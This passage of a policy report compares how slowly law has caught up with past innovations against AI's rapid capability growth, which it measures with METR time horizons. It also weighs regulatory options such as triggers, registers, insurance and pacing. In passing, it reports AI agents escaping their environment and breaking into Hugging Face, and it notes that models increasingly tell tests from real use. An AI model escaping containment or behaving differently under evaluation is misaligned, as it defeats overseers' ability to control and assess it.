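| Settled rule | too early to say | too early to say |
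| **Years to first response** | | |
| from first use | 2 | law came first |
| **Years to general statute** | | |
| from first use | 5 | |
| from wide use | about 0 | |
| from disaster | 5 | |
| **Years from first use to working enforcement** | 7 | |

The SEC's 2017 report does not count as the first response because it was neither a statute nor a court ruling. Counting it would cut the lag before the first response to one year. Vermont's act could also count as the general statute, which would cut the lag before a general statute from five years to two. Counting the Ooki DAO judgment as enforcement is generous, since the DAO lost by default.

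The second column is much less certain. AI agents planned and hosted a live event in 2025 and have managed shops in other experiments, but a human or an ordinary company stood behind each project. The first response depends on counting Idaho's refusal to grant AI personhood as a law about AI-run companies. On a stricter reading, there has been no response yet, only bills and proposals.

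## AI capabilities and AI legislation, 2021 to 2026

The European Commission, which drafts laws for the European Union, proposed an act on artificial intelligence on April 21, 2021. It entered into force 39 months later, which is quick compared with the laws on life insurance or railway brakes. But AI changed so much in those months that lawmakers had to add rules for a kind of model the Commission had left out. A measure of AI ability from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, can be used to estimate how much AI changes during a delay of that length.

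### The European timetable

The Commission's draft sorted AI systems by what people would use them for. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and put strict requirements on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. A developer therefore had to know a system's intended purpose. A model that can write code, draft a contract and rank job applicants has no single purpose, so it did not fit this scheme well.

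EU governments were already discussing how to regulate general-purpose AI models in 2022, and OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that November made the question urgent. The European Parliament added duties for these models in June 2023, and negotiators settled the text that December. Under the final AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold the Commission can change without a new act.

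ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. If the EU had passed the act in 18 months, the law would probably have had no useful rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT, so some of the delay improved it.

The duties start in stages, under the original schedule in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) and later changes to it.

| Date | Step | Months from proposal |
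|---|---|---|
| August 1, 2024 | The act enters into force | 39 |
| February 2, 2025 | First bans apply | 45 |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| August 2, 2026 | The act applies generally, and the AI Office gains its full enforcement role | 63 |
| December 2, 2026 | Further bans apply | 67 |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply (originally August 2026) | 79 |
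| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply (originally August 2027) | 87 |

The Commission proposed the two postponements on November 19, 2025, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Its main reason was that the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were not ready. Under Britain's railway safety law of 1889, by contrast, inspectors settled the details before the duty became compulsory.

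Parliament approved the changes on June 16, 2026, and the governments followed on June 29, according to Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The changes took effect on July 27, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started. The amending law took just over eight months, about a fifth as long as the original act. As well as relaxing rules, it banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

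For general-purpose models, the 2024 act is both the EU's first response and its general statute. Working enforcement is harder to date. ComplexDiscovery (2026) noted that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, kept its August 2, 2026 start date for full enforcement. Four months is too short to judge whether the office uses its powers well. The high-risk rules cannot have working enforcement before December 2027.

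### California, New York and Congress

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them if a model caused a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. A vetoed bill does not count as a legal response, though this one shaped the next bill.

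Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It dropped most of what developers had opposed in SB 1047 and focused on disclosure. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 is the first American response aimed at the makers of frontier AI. It is also a general statute, though a thin one, because it requires developers to publish a safety plan but lets them decide most of what it contains.

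New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. It requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the state is setting up an office to oversee the developers. The act is a general statute for New York, but the state cannot enforce it until the amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027. METR also lists an Illinois law, SB 315, among those that cover frontier developers.

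Congress has not passed a general AI statute. The closest it has come to a first response is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Three broader proposals were pending in early December 2026, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares them.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set up federal oversight but no binding safety standards.
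- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, so far only a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable to third parties for what their models do unintentionally.

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Any of them would be a general statute if Congress passed it. Working enforcement would still take time, since most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months.

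### How METR measures ability

METR measures an AI model's time horizon, the length of task that the model succeeds at in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and an AI usually works several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark automatically.
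2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For two people who needed one hour and four hours, that is two hours. It estimates the length of the remaining tasks in other ways.
3. It runs the AI six times on each task and checks for cheating.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50 percent.

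The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the time a task takes a human, so multiplying that time by a given number always changes the odds of success by the same factor. Suppose an AI completes 90 percent of 15-minute tasks and 50 percent of two-hour tasks, which gives it a time horizon of two hours. Two hours is eight times 15 minutes, so the curve predicts a 10 percent success rate on 16-hour tasks, which are eight times longer again.

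An AI has an even chance, on average, of completing tasks as long as its horizon, but its chance varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

In March 2025, METR found that the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, and that this horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, a larger set of tasks gave a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) for the period since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old set (*METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*). By May the best models had outgrown the larger set too, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Using new and harder tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on November 20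 that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### From months to doublings

Dividing a legal lag by the doubling time gives the number of doublings that fit within it. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the EU's 39-month lag contains 10.8 doublings, which multiply the horizon by about 1,800. At the seven-month rate, it contains 5.6 doublings, which multiply the horizon by about 48.

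The seven-month doubling time better describes the period when the EU was legislating, because METR's long-run trend covers those years. The 3.6-month doubling time applies to a law proposed now. If Congress took 39 months to enact a law, starting in November 2026, and the recent rate continued, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to about 24 years of full-time human work by early 2030. At the seven-month rate, it would grow to nearly eight months of work.

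The table converts several of the delays described above.

| Delay | Months | Doublings at 3.6 months | Doublings at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU act, proposal to entry into force | 39 | 10.8 | 5.6 |
| EU act, proposal to AI Office's full enforcement role | 63 | 17.5 | 9.0 |
| EU act, proposal to duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 79 | 21.9 | 11.3 |
| EU postponement, proposal to entry into force | 8 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
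| California, introduction of SB 1047 to start of SB 53 | 23 | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| New York, introduction of RAISE Act to start | 22 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| SAFE AI Act, passage to start of most measures | 18 | 5.0 | 2.6 |

The number of doublings depends as much on the choice of rate as on the choice of law. New York's 22 months at the faster rate contain slightly more doublings than the EU's 39 months at the slower rate.

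### How much the doublings can bear

The trend is more reliable than any single measurement. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another.

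Even a 10 percent error in the doubling time compounds over several years. If the true doubling time is between 3.2 and 4 months, the horizon doubles between ten and twelve times in 39 months and grows by a factor of about 900 to more than 4,000. The number of doublings is therefore safer to quote than the total growth.

Doublings of the time horizon also don't represent equal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AIs, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, the relationship was close to the one METR assumes,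 so the problem affects comparisons with models from 2023 or 2024 more than comparisons among recent models.

A larger doubt is that the tasks may not resemble ordinary work. METR (2026) warned that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer tasks than on software, and that a 50 percent success rate is useless for work that needs 98 percent. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates on METR's scale with OpenAI's and Google's data on AI performance in their own work. At 80 percent success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

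The 33-fold gap matters less to lawmakers than it first appears. It equals about five doublings, so if AI's performance on real work improves at the benchmark's pace, it trails the benchmark by about 18 months, less than half the time the EU took to pass its act. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, the conversion overstates the change that lawmakers face, though four months is a short period to judge a trend by.

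METR is cautious about very long horizons. Its tasks are self-contained, while projects that take people months usually involve colleagues and changing instructions, so it is unclear exactly what a horizon of several years would mean. The 24-year projection indicates how fast the measured horizon is growing and should not be read as a description of AI in 2030.

### Adoption, harm and the law already in force

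A time horizon measures what a model can do in a test, but not how many people use the model, what damage it does or, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out, how many jobs it displaces. All of these matter in judging whether a law is late.

Use has grown quickly but unevenly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population did, but in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably less than a tenth did. By the measures used for insurance and railways, wide use therefore came years later in some places than in others, although a model's time horizon is the same everywhere.

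Harm does not follow the horizon closely either. A model with a horizon of a few minutes can produce a convincing fake photograph, and doubling its horizon does not double the harm. Other dangers, such as break-ins to well-defended networks, may appear suddenly once a model can finish a long chain of steps. Lawmakers need to know which doublings make such dangers possible, and they cannot learn that from a smooth curve.

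The conversion also includes only new statutes, though courts and regulators have applied older law from the start. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority used a 2016 privacy regulation to order OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through the chatbot. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer after its chatbot misinformed them about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal treated it as part of the airline's website.

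In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) argues that new statutes can wait because American officials could already use consumer protection powers, product recalls, discrimination cases and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI. Rinehart compares the power to regulate with a financial option, which lets its holder act later, when more is known. Regulating too early gives up some of the option's value.

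The argument works best where damage is small, visible and repairable. Air Canada's customer, for example, could show a screenshot and recover a few hundred dollars. The option to wait loses value if the chance to act well may disappear in the meantime, as it does when an industry grows around an unsafe practice or the first accident is irreversible. The existence of 500 documents also doesn't mean that any of them covers a catastrophic failure. Rinehart accepts that the federal government, not the states, should handle speculative risks, but thinks detecting them matters more than preventing them.

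AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their dangers arrives slowly. Governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". It resembles Collingridge's dilemma, except that the evidence may get worse as the stakes rise. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testing before release may miss dangerous abilities.

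They also found that most risk management was still voluntary. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out how they would handle the dangers of more capable models. A few jurisdictions had begun to turn such practices into legal duties, as California did with SB 53. The legislature could move quickly partly because the law required companies to publish something many of them already wrote.

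### What European experts expected

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists whether governments would keep up. It used a Policy Delphi, in which experts answer questionnaires anonymously over several rounds. A classic Delphi study looks for agreement among the experts, but this variant is designed to bring out their disagreements.

The researchers invited 203 experts in April 2024. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, and 12 of them answered both, so the panel had 29 members. Most were academics, think-tank and NGO staff or EU officials. In the first round they rated how likely and how desirable certain developments were, on scales from 1 to 5, and in the second they answered questions mostly about policy choices.

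One statement was that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving regulatory gaps. In the first round, 81 percent of respondents called this likely or very likely, and nobody called it unlikely. Eighty-six percent thought it undesirable.

| First-round statement | Likely or very likely | Desirable or very desirable |
|---|---|---|
| AI will outpace governments, leaving regulatory gaps | 81% | 0% |
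| Governments will severely restrict larger models on safety grounds | 9% | 48% |
| Robust global AI governance will exist by 2030 | 28% | 86% |
| The EU act's risk-based approach will prove future-proof | 34% | not clear-cut |

In a panel of 22, 81 percent is about 18 people. Only one in seven invited experts took part, and those with strong views about regulation may have been more likely to reply. Two first-round respondents came from industry. The statement about gaps also combined two claims, since AI could advance faster than governments could respond without leaving gaps if older law covered the new uses. One respondent made a similar point, writing that regulation does not always lag and that law sets the values new technology must meet. The study is good evidence of what a group of informed Europeans expected, but not of how likely the gap was.

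The second round is more useful for lawmakers because it covered what would keep the EU act from going out of date. Eighty-four percent of respondents said it was important to give the AI Office and national authorities enough resources, and two-thirds said it was very important. Updating the act through secondary rules came next, at 78 percent. Sixty-one percent rated a technology-neutral definition of AI as important, which the EU had treated as a main safeguard against obsolescence. Eighty percent rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation.

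The experts' emphasis on enforcement fits the slow start of the American railroad coupler law. One respondent hoped that the EU AI Act's amendment procedures would keep it current, but noted that past EU updates had been slow. The first big amendment came quickly, but it mainly postponed the act's requirements.

### The dates

| Clock | Frontier AI, European Union | Frontier AI, United States |
|---|---|---|
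| First use | 2020 | 2020 |
| Wide use | 2023 | 2023 |
| Visible disaster | no agreed date | no agreed date |
| First response | 2024, AI Act | 2025, California |
| General statute | 2024, AI Act | 2025, California |
| Working enforcement | August 2026 at the earliest | 2026 at the earliest |
| Settled rule | too early to say | too early to say |
| **Years to general statute** | | |
| from first use | 4 | 5 |
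| from wide use | 1 | 2 |

First use is dated from the year OpenAI opened its GPT-3 model to outside developers, and wide use from the year after ChatGPT's release. Both dates are judgments, and starting from an earlier model would lengthen every interval. The American column gives the leading state's dates. A strict reader could instead date the American response from 2024, when Utah passed a law on disclosing the use of generative AI, or count the United States as still having no general statute because Congress has not passed one.

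Both lags are shorter in years than those of the nine restraining statutes in the historical cases. The quickest of these, Britain's railway act of 1840, took ten years and, like SB 53, gave officials little power.

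## What the historical lags imply for governing AI

Writers on AI policy mostly treat the slowness of law as a warning. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei argues that Congress can take several years to act, while in that time AI can go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that build the most capable models. When supported by the history of companies, insurance and railways, the argument has four premises.

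1. Law took decades to catch up with new forms of organization.
2. Law will be about as slow with AI.
3. AI's abilities change within months.
4. Some of the harm in the meantime is irreversible.

The conclusion is that waiting for the law to adapt is unsafe.

### How well the premises hold

The median wait for a general statute was 56 years, counting from the first use of a new form of organization. But that figure mostly reflects how long legislatures took when nobody pressed them. After a disaster they sometimes acted within months, and those quick laws worked better when somebody had already prepared them, as British railway inspectors had before the Armagh rail disaster.

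The evidence so far suggests that law will not be as slow with AI. The European Union and California had general statutes within about five years of first use. Officials have moved even faster with powers they already had. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials thought it had similar capabilities. Export controls let officials stop a release, but they exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals and contain no standard for deciding when a model is safe enough to sell.

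AI's abilities do change within months, which can make rules that describe the technology obsolete, but the duty to take reasonable care still applies when a model improves. Thresholds based on computing power already have this problem. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, object that many more models than lawmakers intended will soon pass the thresholds in California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects that such thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from further training after the main run.

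The historical record includes many irreversible harms, such as the deaths of brakemen between railroad cars, but in every case lawmakers could still act later. The argument about AI depends on a stronger claim, that delay could leave people unable to correct the mistake at all. The historical cases can neither establish this claim nor rule it out, because they all come from societies that survived their mistakes, so the evidence has to come from AI itself.

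Even if all four premises were true, they would justify acting now only if acting now were less dangerous than waiting. The Bubble Act, for example, was an early law that harmed its main sponsor's rivals more than it helped the public.

### Could AI speed up lawmaking?

The law might catch up faster if AI helped to write it. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, notes that a Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, that the United Arab Emirates plans to do so nationally, and that the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans something similar for its regulations.

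Drafting rarely took the most time, however. New York had a draft bill to compensate injured workers in 1898, but unions, employers and judges delayed a lasting law until 1913. AI might help more with the stages before and after drafting. It could search accident reports for patterns that inspectors had missed, or check thousands of company filings that a small agency would never read. But it could also write objections and lobbying letters just as quickly.

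Kolt worries more about what would happen if AI did speed up lawmaking. People might be unable to learn what the law is before it changes again, and rules that adapt in real time to each case would no longer be general or public, as law is supposed to be. If many governments relied on the same few models, one model's errors and values would spread through all their laws. An AI system that helped to write the rules for AI would also have a conflict of interest. A shorter lag is therefore not worth every risk, especially since some of the delay in the historical cases was time people needed to read a bill and oppose it.

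### Wait and learn

The most direct reply to the argument is that regulating too late is usually a smaller mistake than regulating too early. Dickinson and Frazier describe statutes as sticky because firms build their business around a law once it exists and then have reason to defend it, even if it is badly designed. A large state's rules can also spread. California's flammability standard for furniture in effect became a national one, and the flame retardants that manufacturers used to meet it turned out to carry health risks. Dickinson adds that American agencies now face so many procedural hurdles that they often avoid updating their rules.

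A small calculation shows when Rinehart's option to regulate later is worth keeping. Suppose a rule would cost society 20 units a year, and there is a one in ten chance that the danger it prevents is real. Without a rule, a real danger would do 100 units of damage in the first year. After that year, everyone knows whether the danger is real. Legislators consider the next ten years and can pass a permanent rule, pass a rule that expires after a year unless they renew it, or wait a year.

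| Damage if the danger is real | Permanent rule now | Expiring rule now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 38 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 38 | 118 |

The permanent rule costs 20 a year for ten years. The expiring rule costs 20 in the first year, plus an expected 18 because there is a one in ten chance that legislators keep it for nine more years. Waiting avoids the first 20 but adds a tenth of the damage. It is slightly better than the expiring rule when the damage is modest and much worse when the damage is large. The permanent rule is the worst choice in both rows.

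If legislators insist on acting, Dickinson and Frazier recommend sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date. They also suggest sunrise clauses, which keep a law from taking effect until an agency has the staff and tests to enforce it, and a compulsory review of whether the law worked. They doubt that politicians will pass laws with these provisions, so they would rather rely on the common law. A court can hold a company liable for a chatbot's defamatory output without a new statute, and a lawsuit brings out facts that legislators could not have foreseen.

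British railway safety is the best historical support for waiting. Nobody could have written the 1889 act in 1840, because two of the three remedies it required did not exist yet. But Britain learned from the wait because an 1840 act already required companies to report accidents and let the government appoint inspectors to study them.

The main objection is that the common law is not a neutral default, as injured American railroad workers found. The calculation also assumes that a year's experience is enough to show who was right, which is doubtful for AI because models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

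### Count from adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the timing of AI's effects on society should be judged by how quickly people put it to use, rather than by its capabilities. A new method has little effect until someone builds products on it, and the products have little effect until organizations change how they work. American factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because they first had to redesign their buildings around small motors. On this view, AI's effects will arrive over decades, and lawmakers will have roughly as much time to respond as they have always had. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that time to build resilience, meaning defenses that limit the damage from many kinds of failure.

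The historical lags support them in one respect, since a general statute typically came much sooner after wide use than after first use.

But some of AI's dangers do not depend on wide use. In August 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Adoption has also been quick where it needs only a phone or a laptop. Ball adds that the cost of a given ability falls roughly tenfold within about a year, so what only a few labs can do now will soon be available to many people, some of them malicious. Counting the lag from adoption is reasonable for AI in hospitals or courts, where institutions control the pace, but much less so for cyberattacks.

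### Rules that switch on later

Legislators who worry about acting too early or too late could pass a law now that takes effect only under stated conditions. Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* proposes a set of devices for this. A trigger switches a duty on at a stated point, a sliding scale tightens it as models improve, and a decision tree sets different rules for different outcomes. For example, a law could raise unemployment benefits if AI destroyed jobs and improve sick leave if it created them. Skladany expects labs to benefit too, because they would know the rules in advance. Several labs have already made voluntary promises of this form, committing to specific safeguards if their models gain specific abilities.

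The American law on train brakes let the Interstate Commerce Commission raise the required share of braked cars without a new act of Congress.

To estimate how much time a trigger would save, suppose two bills each need 22 months to take effect after introduction, as New York's RAISE Act did. The first reaches Congress in January 2027 and requires outside testing of the strongest models once any public model has a time horizon of 216 hours, about five weeks of full-time work. The best public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026, so the trigger is three doublings away. The second is an ordinary bill that Congress introduces only when models reach 216 hours.

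| Event | If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Models reach 216 hours | October 2027 | August 2028 |
| Trigger law starts | November 2028, 13 months late | November 2028, 3 months late |
| Ordinary law starts | August 2029, 22 months late | June 2030, 22 months late |

The trigger law starts earlier than the ordinary law by exactly the head start Congress gave itself, 9 months in one case and 19 in the other. It is still late in both, because a trigger cannot work until the law containing it exists. At the faster rate, models would already exceed the threshold by a factor of about 12 when the trigger law started, compared with about 70 for the ordinary law. A threshold that models had not yet reached in November 2028 would have to be above roughly 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

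The threshold also needs a reliable test, and models keep becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure. A statute that named one test would be tied to it even after it stopped working, but letting an agency choose the test would give that agency most of the power. Developers would also have a reason to score just under the threshold.

The more serious objection is that legislators can switch a trigger off, so it protects the public when they are slow but not when they change their minds. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI just before they were due to start, and no British government used its power under the 1844 act to buy railways.

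### Registers and licensed private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield thinks the debate over governing AI concentrates too much on rules and too little on the institutions that produce them. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), she rejects the view that AI is a normal technology that normal legal methods can handle. Companies keep most of the relevant knowledge secret, and scientists cannot yet predict a model's behavior from its design. Cars and medical devices were easier to regulate because regulators could buy and test them.

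In July 2023, Hadfield and two colleagues proposed a register of frontier models. Developers would tell the government how much computing power and data they had used, where the data came from, which tests they had run and what risks they knew of, but they would not have to meet any standard. The information would stay confidential. Commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so they would have to check, much as banks must check that a business customer exists. If a serious danger emerged, officials could suspend a model's registration, and customers would have to stop using it.

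Britain's history supports starting with a register. The companies act of 1844 created a registrar, and Parliament added limited liability, warning labels and simpler winding-up rules over the next twelve years. Massachusetts could enforce its reserve law only because Elizur Wright had data on every insurer's policies.

Dickinson and Frazier object that disclosure produces only paperwork unless experts read it. They cite American environmental impact statements, which can cost $250,000 to $2 million each, although the government has little information on whether they are worth it. Ball objects to regulating individual models, because developers update them almost weekly. Ball would instead regulate the company that builds them, including its research practices and the models it keeps for itself.

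A register would not create any safety rules. For that, Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose what they call regulatory markets.

1. The government sets an outcome. For example, a model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon than other available tools already do.
2. It licenses several private regulators, each with its own tests and requirements for reaching that outcome.
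3. Every AI developer must hire one of them and follow its requirements.
4. The government checks the results and can withdraw the license of a regulator whose customers miss the outcome.

The hope is that private regulators will invest in better tests to win business, while officials need only judge results. The nearest precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that makes and enforces rules for American securities dealers under the SEC's supervision. The match is imperfect because the Authority has no competitors and the SEC approves its rules in advance instead of judging their results.

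Hadfield accepts that a private regulator will be tempted to go easy on customers, but argues that losing its license would put it out of business. The London Stock Exchange is a reason for doubt, because it could screen new companies well but let many in by a lighter route. A government may also hesitate to withdraw a license. There are only a few frontier developers, so a private regulator might depend on one of them for a third of its income, and withdrawing its license would leave that developer without a regulator. Competition between private regulators seems more promising in fields with hundreds of customers, such as AI for hiring.

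Ball's version is voluntary. A developer that joined would have to meet a higher standard of care, which a licensed private body would verify. In return, victims could not sue it when a customer misused its models. Ball prefers this to a central regulator partly because schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies would lobby such an agency to slow products that compete with them. Ball also argues that Congress underfunds agencies it claims to support, such as the office that enforces export controls on AI chips.

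Workers' compensation was a similar trade, in which employers paid injured workers for every accident and escaped most lawsuits. But someone who lost their savings to an AI-assisted fraud might get no money, because they would have only an assurance that the developer had been careful and a claim against a criminal who may be impossible to find.

### Insurers and voluntary codes

Insurers could also act as regulators. Like an A-corp with few assets, even a large AI company has little financial reason to worry about damage beyond what it could pay for. If the law required it to insure against the rest, the insurer would want to know how it trained and safeguarded its models, and would charge more for carelessness, much as marine underwriters set conditions on a ship's crew.

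Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, expects the benefit of insurance to be largest for rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders, because customers already punish a firm for a bad product. The market will not supply that coverage by itself. Trout recommends a narrow mandate requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes with one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. A developer could not satisfy the mandate with an insurer that it alone owned, since it would still bear its own losses.

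The objection is that nobody has the loss records needed to set a price. An insurer that charged too little, or that faced many claims at once from one flawed model, could run out of cash as AIG did.

Soft law (codes, guidelines and standards that no court enforces) is the quickest way to respond when legislation lags. London's marine insurers had a code some 160 years before Parliament passed a statute on who could buy a policy, though the code did little for outsiders. AI companies' safety frameworks have similar limits. Skladany points out that the labs' promises carry no penalties and do not bind every lab, and that companies alone decide how much safety is enough. Hadfield calls this last problem a democratic deficit. Soft law works best as a first draft of legislation, as it did for California's SB 53.

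### Slowing the technology

The remaining answer is to slow AI development instead of speeding up law. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. According to the text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wanted governments and companies to have the option to slow down, but did not ask them to do so immediately.

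Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that no lab can easily slow down alone. Suppose two labs would each gain 3 if both slowed down and 2 if both raced. If only one raced, it would gain 4 and the other 1. Each lab gains 1 more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 2. If an outside authority could hold both to the slower pace, each would gain 3 instead.

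In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the labs, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a managed pace for the frontier as a whole. One speed limit would require labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had already delayed some of its own training.

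OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want labs to agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability and to raise it in steps, with safeguards in place before each one (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the shared measure (Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives each actual next word a one in eight chance, on average, has a perplexity of 8. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that labs could game it.

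Two railway precedents support pacing. Britain's Board of Trade could delay the opening of an unsafe new line, and American railroads, which each gained little by switching couplers alone, came to back a federal standard. However, inspectors could see a railway, while much of the dangerous work on AI happens inside companies before any release, which is the case for putting evaluators inside the labs.

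The pacing Amodei proposes would not slow AI enough for legislation to keep up. Suppose a lab builds a much stronger model every six months, and a three-month wait extends that cycle to nine. A doubling time of 3.6 months would become 5.4, and a law that took as long as the EU's would span about seven doublings instead of eleven. To cut that to two, AI would have to advance at less than a fifth of its current pace. The waits are better understood as time to test one model than as time to pass a law.

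The proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture means an industry steers its regulation to its own benefit. The history of the Bubble Act lends the charge some support.

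Whether the charge fits depends on which companies a rule would hold back. The Bubble Act restrained the South Sea Company's rivals but not the company itself. A limit on the pace of frontier AI development would mostly restrain the leading companies and give others time to catch up. Compulsory tests and audits are more suspicious, since their cost falls hardest on small developers. The plan contains both kinds of rule. Even if the charge is true, the danger may be real, because a company can be right about a risk and still profit from the remedy.

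### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Several of these disagreements are about facts that people could collect but haven't yet. Supporters of waiting assume that small AI accidents will come before large ones and will be visible. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that assumption, and a few years of compulsory incident reports would test it. A government could also license several private regulators in one field and compare results to learn whether they compete by being rigorous or by being lenient. It is harder to find out in advance whether China would match an American slowdown, so supporters of pacing have to guess.

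Other disagreements would remain whatever the evidence showed. Dickinson and Frazier care most about the inventions that a bad law would prevent, while Amodei cares most about the catastrophe that a missing law would allow. How a person ranks these losses depends partly on how much they mind strangers being exposed to a risk they did not choose. Ball and Trout differ over who should pay when a careful developer's model does harm anyway. People who fear large companies and people who fear the state will judge the same licensing agency differently, even if they agree on how well it works.

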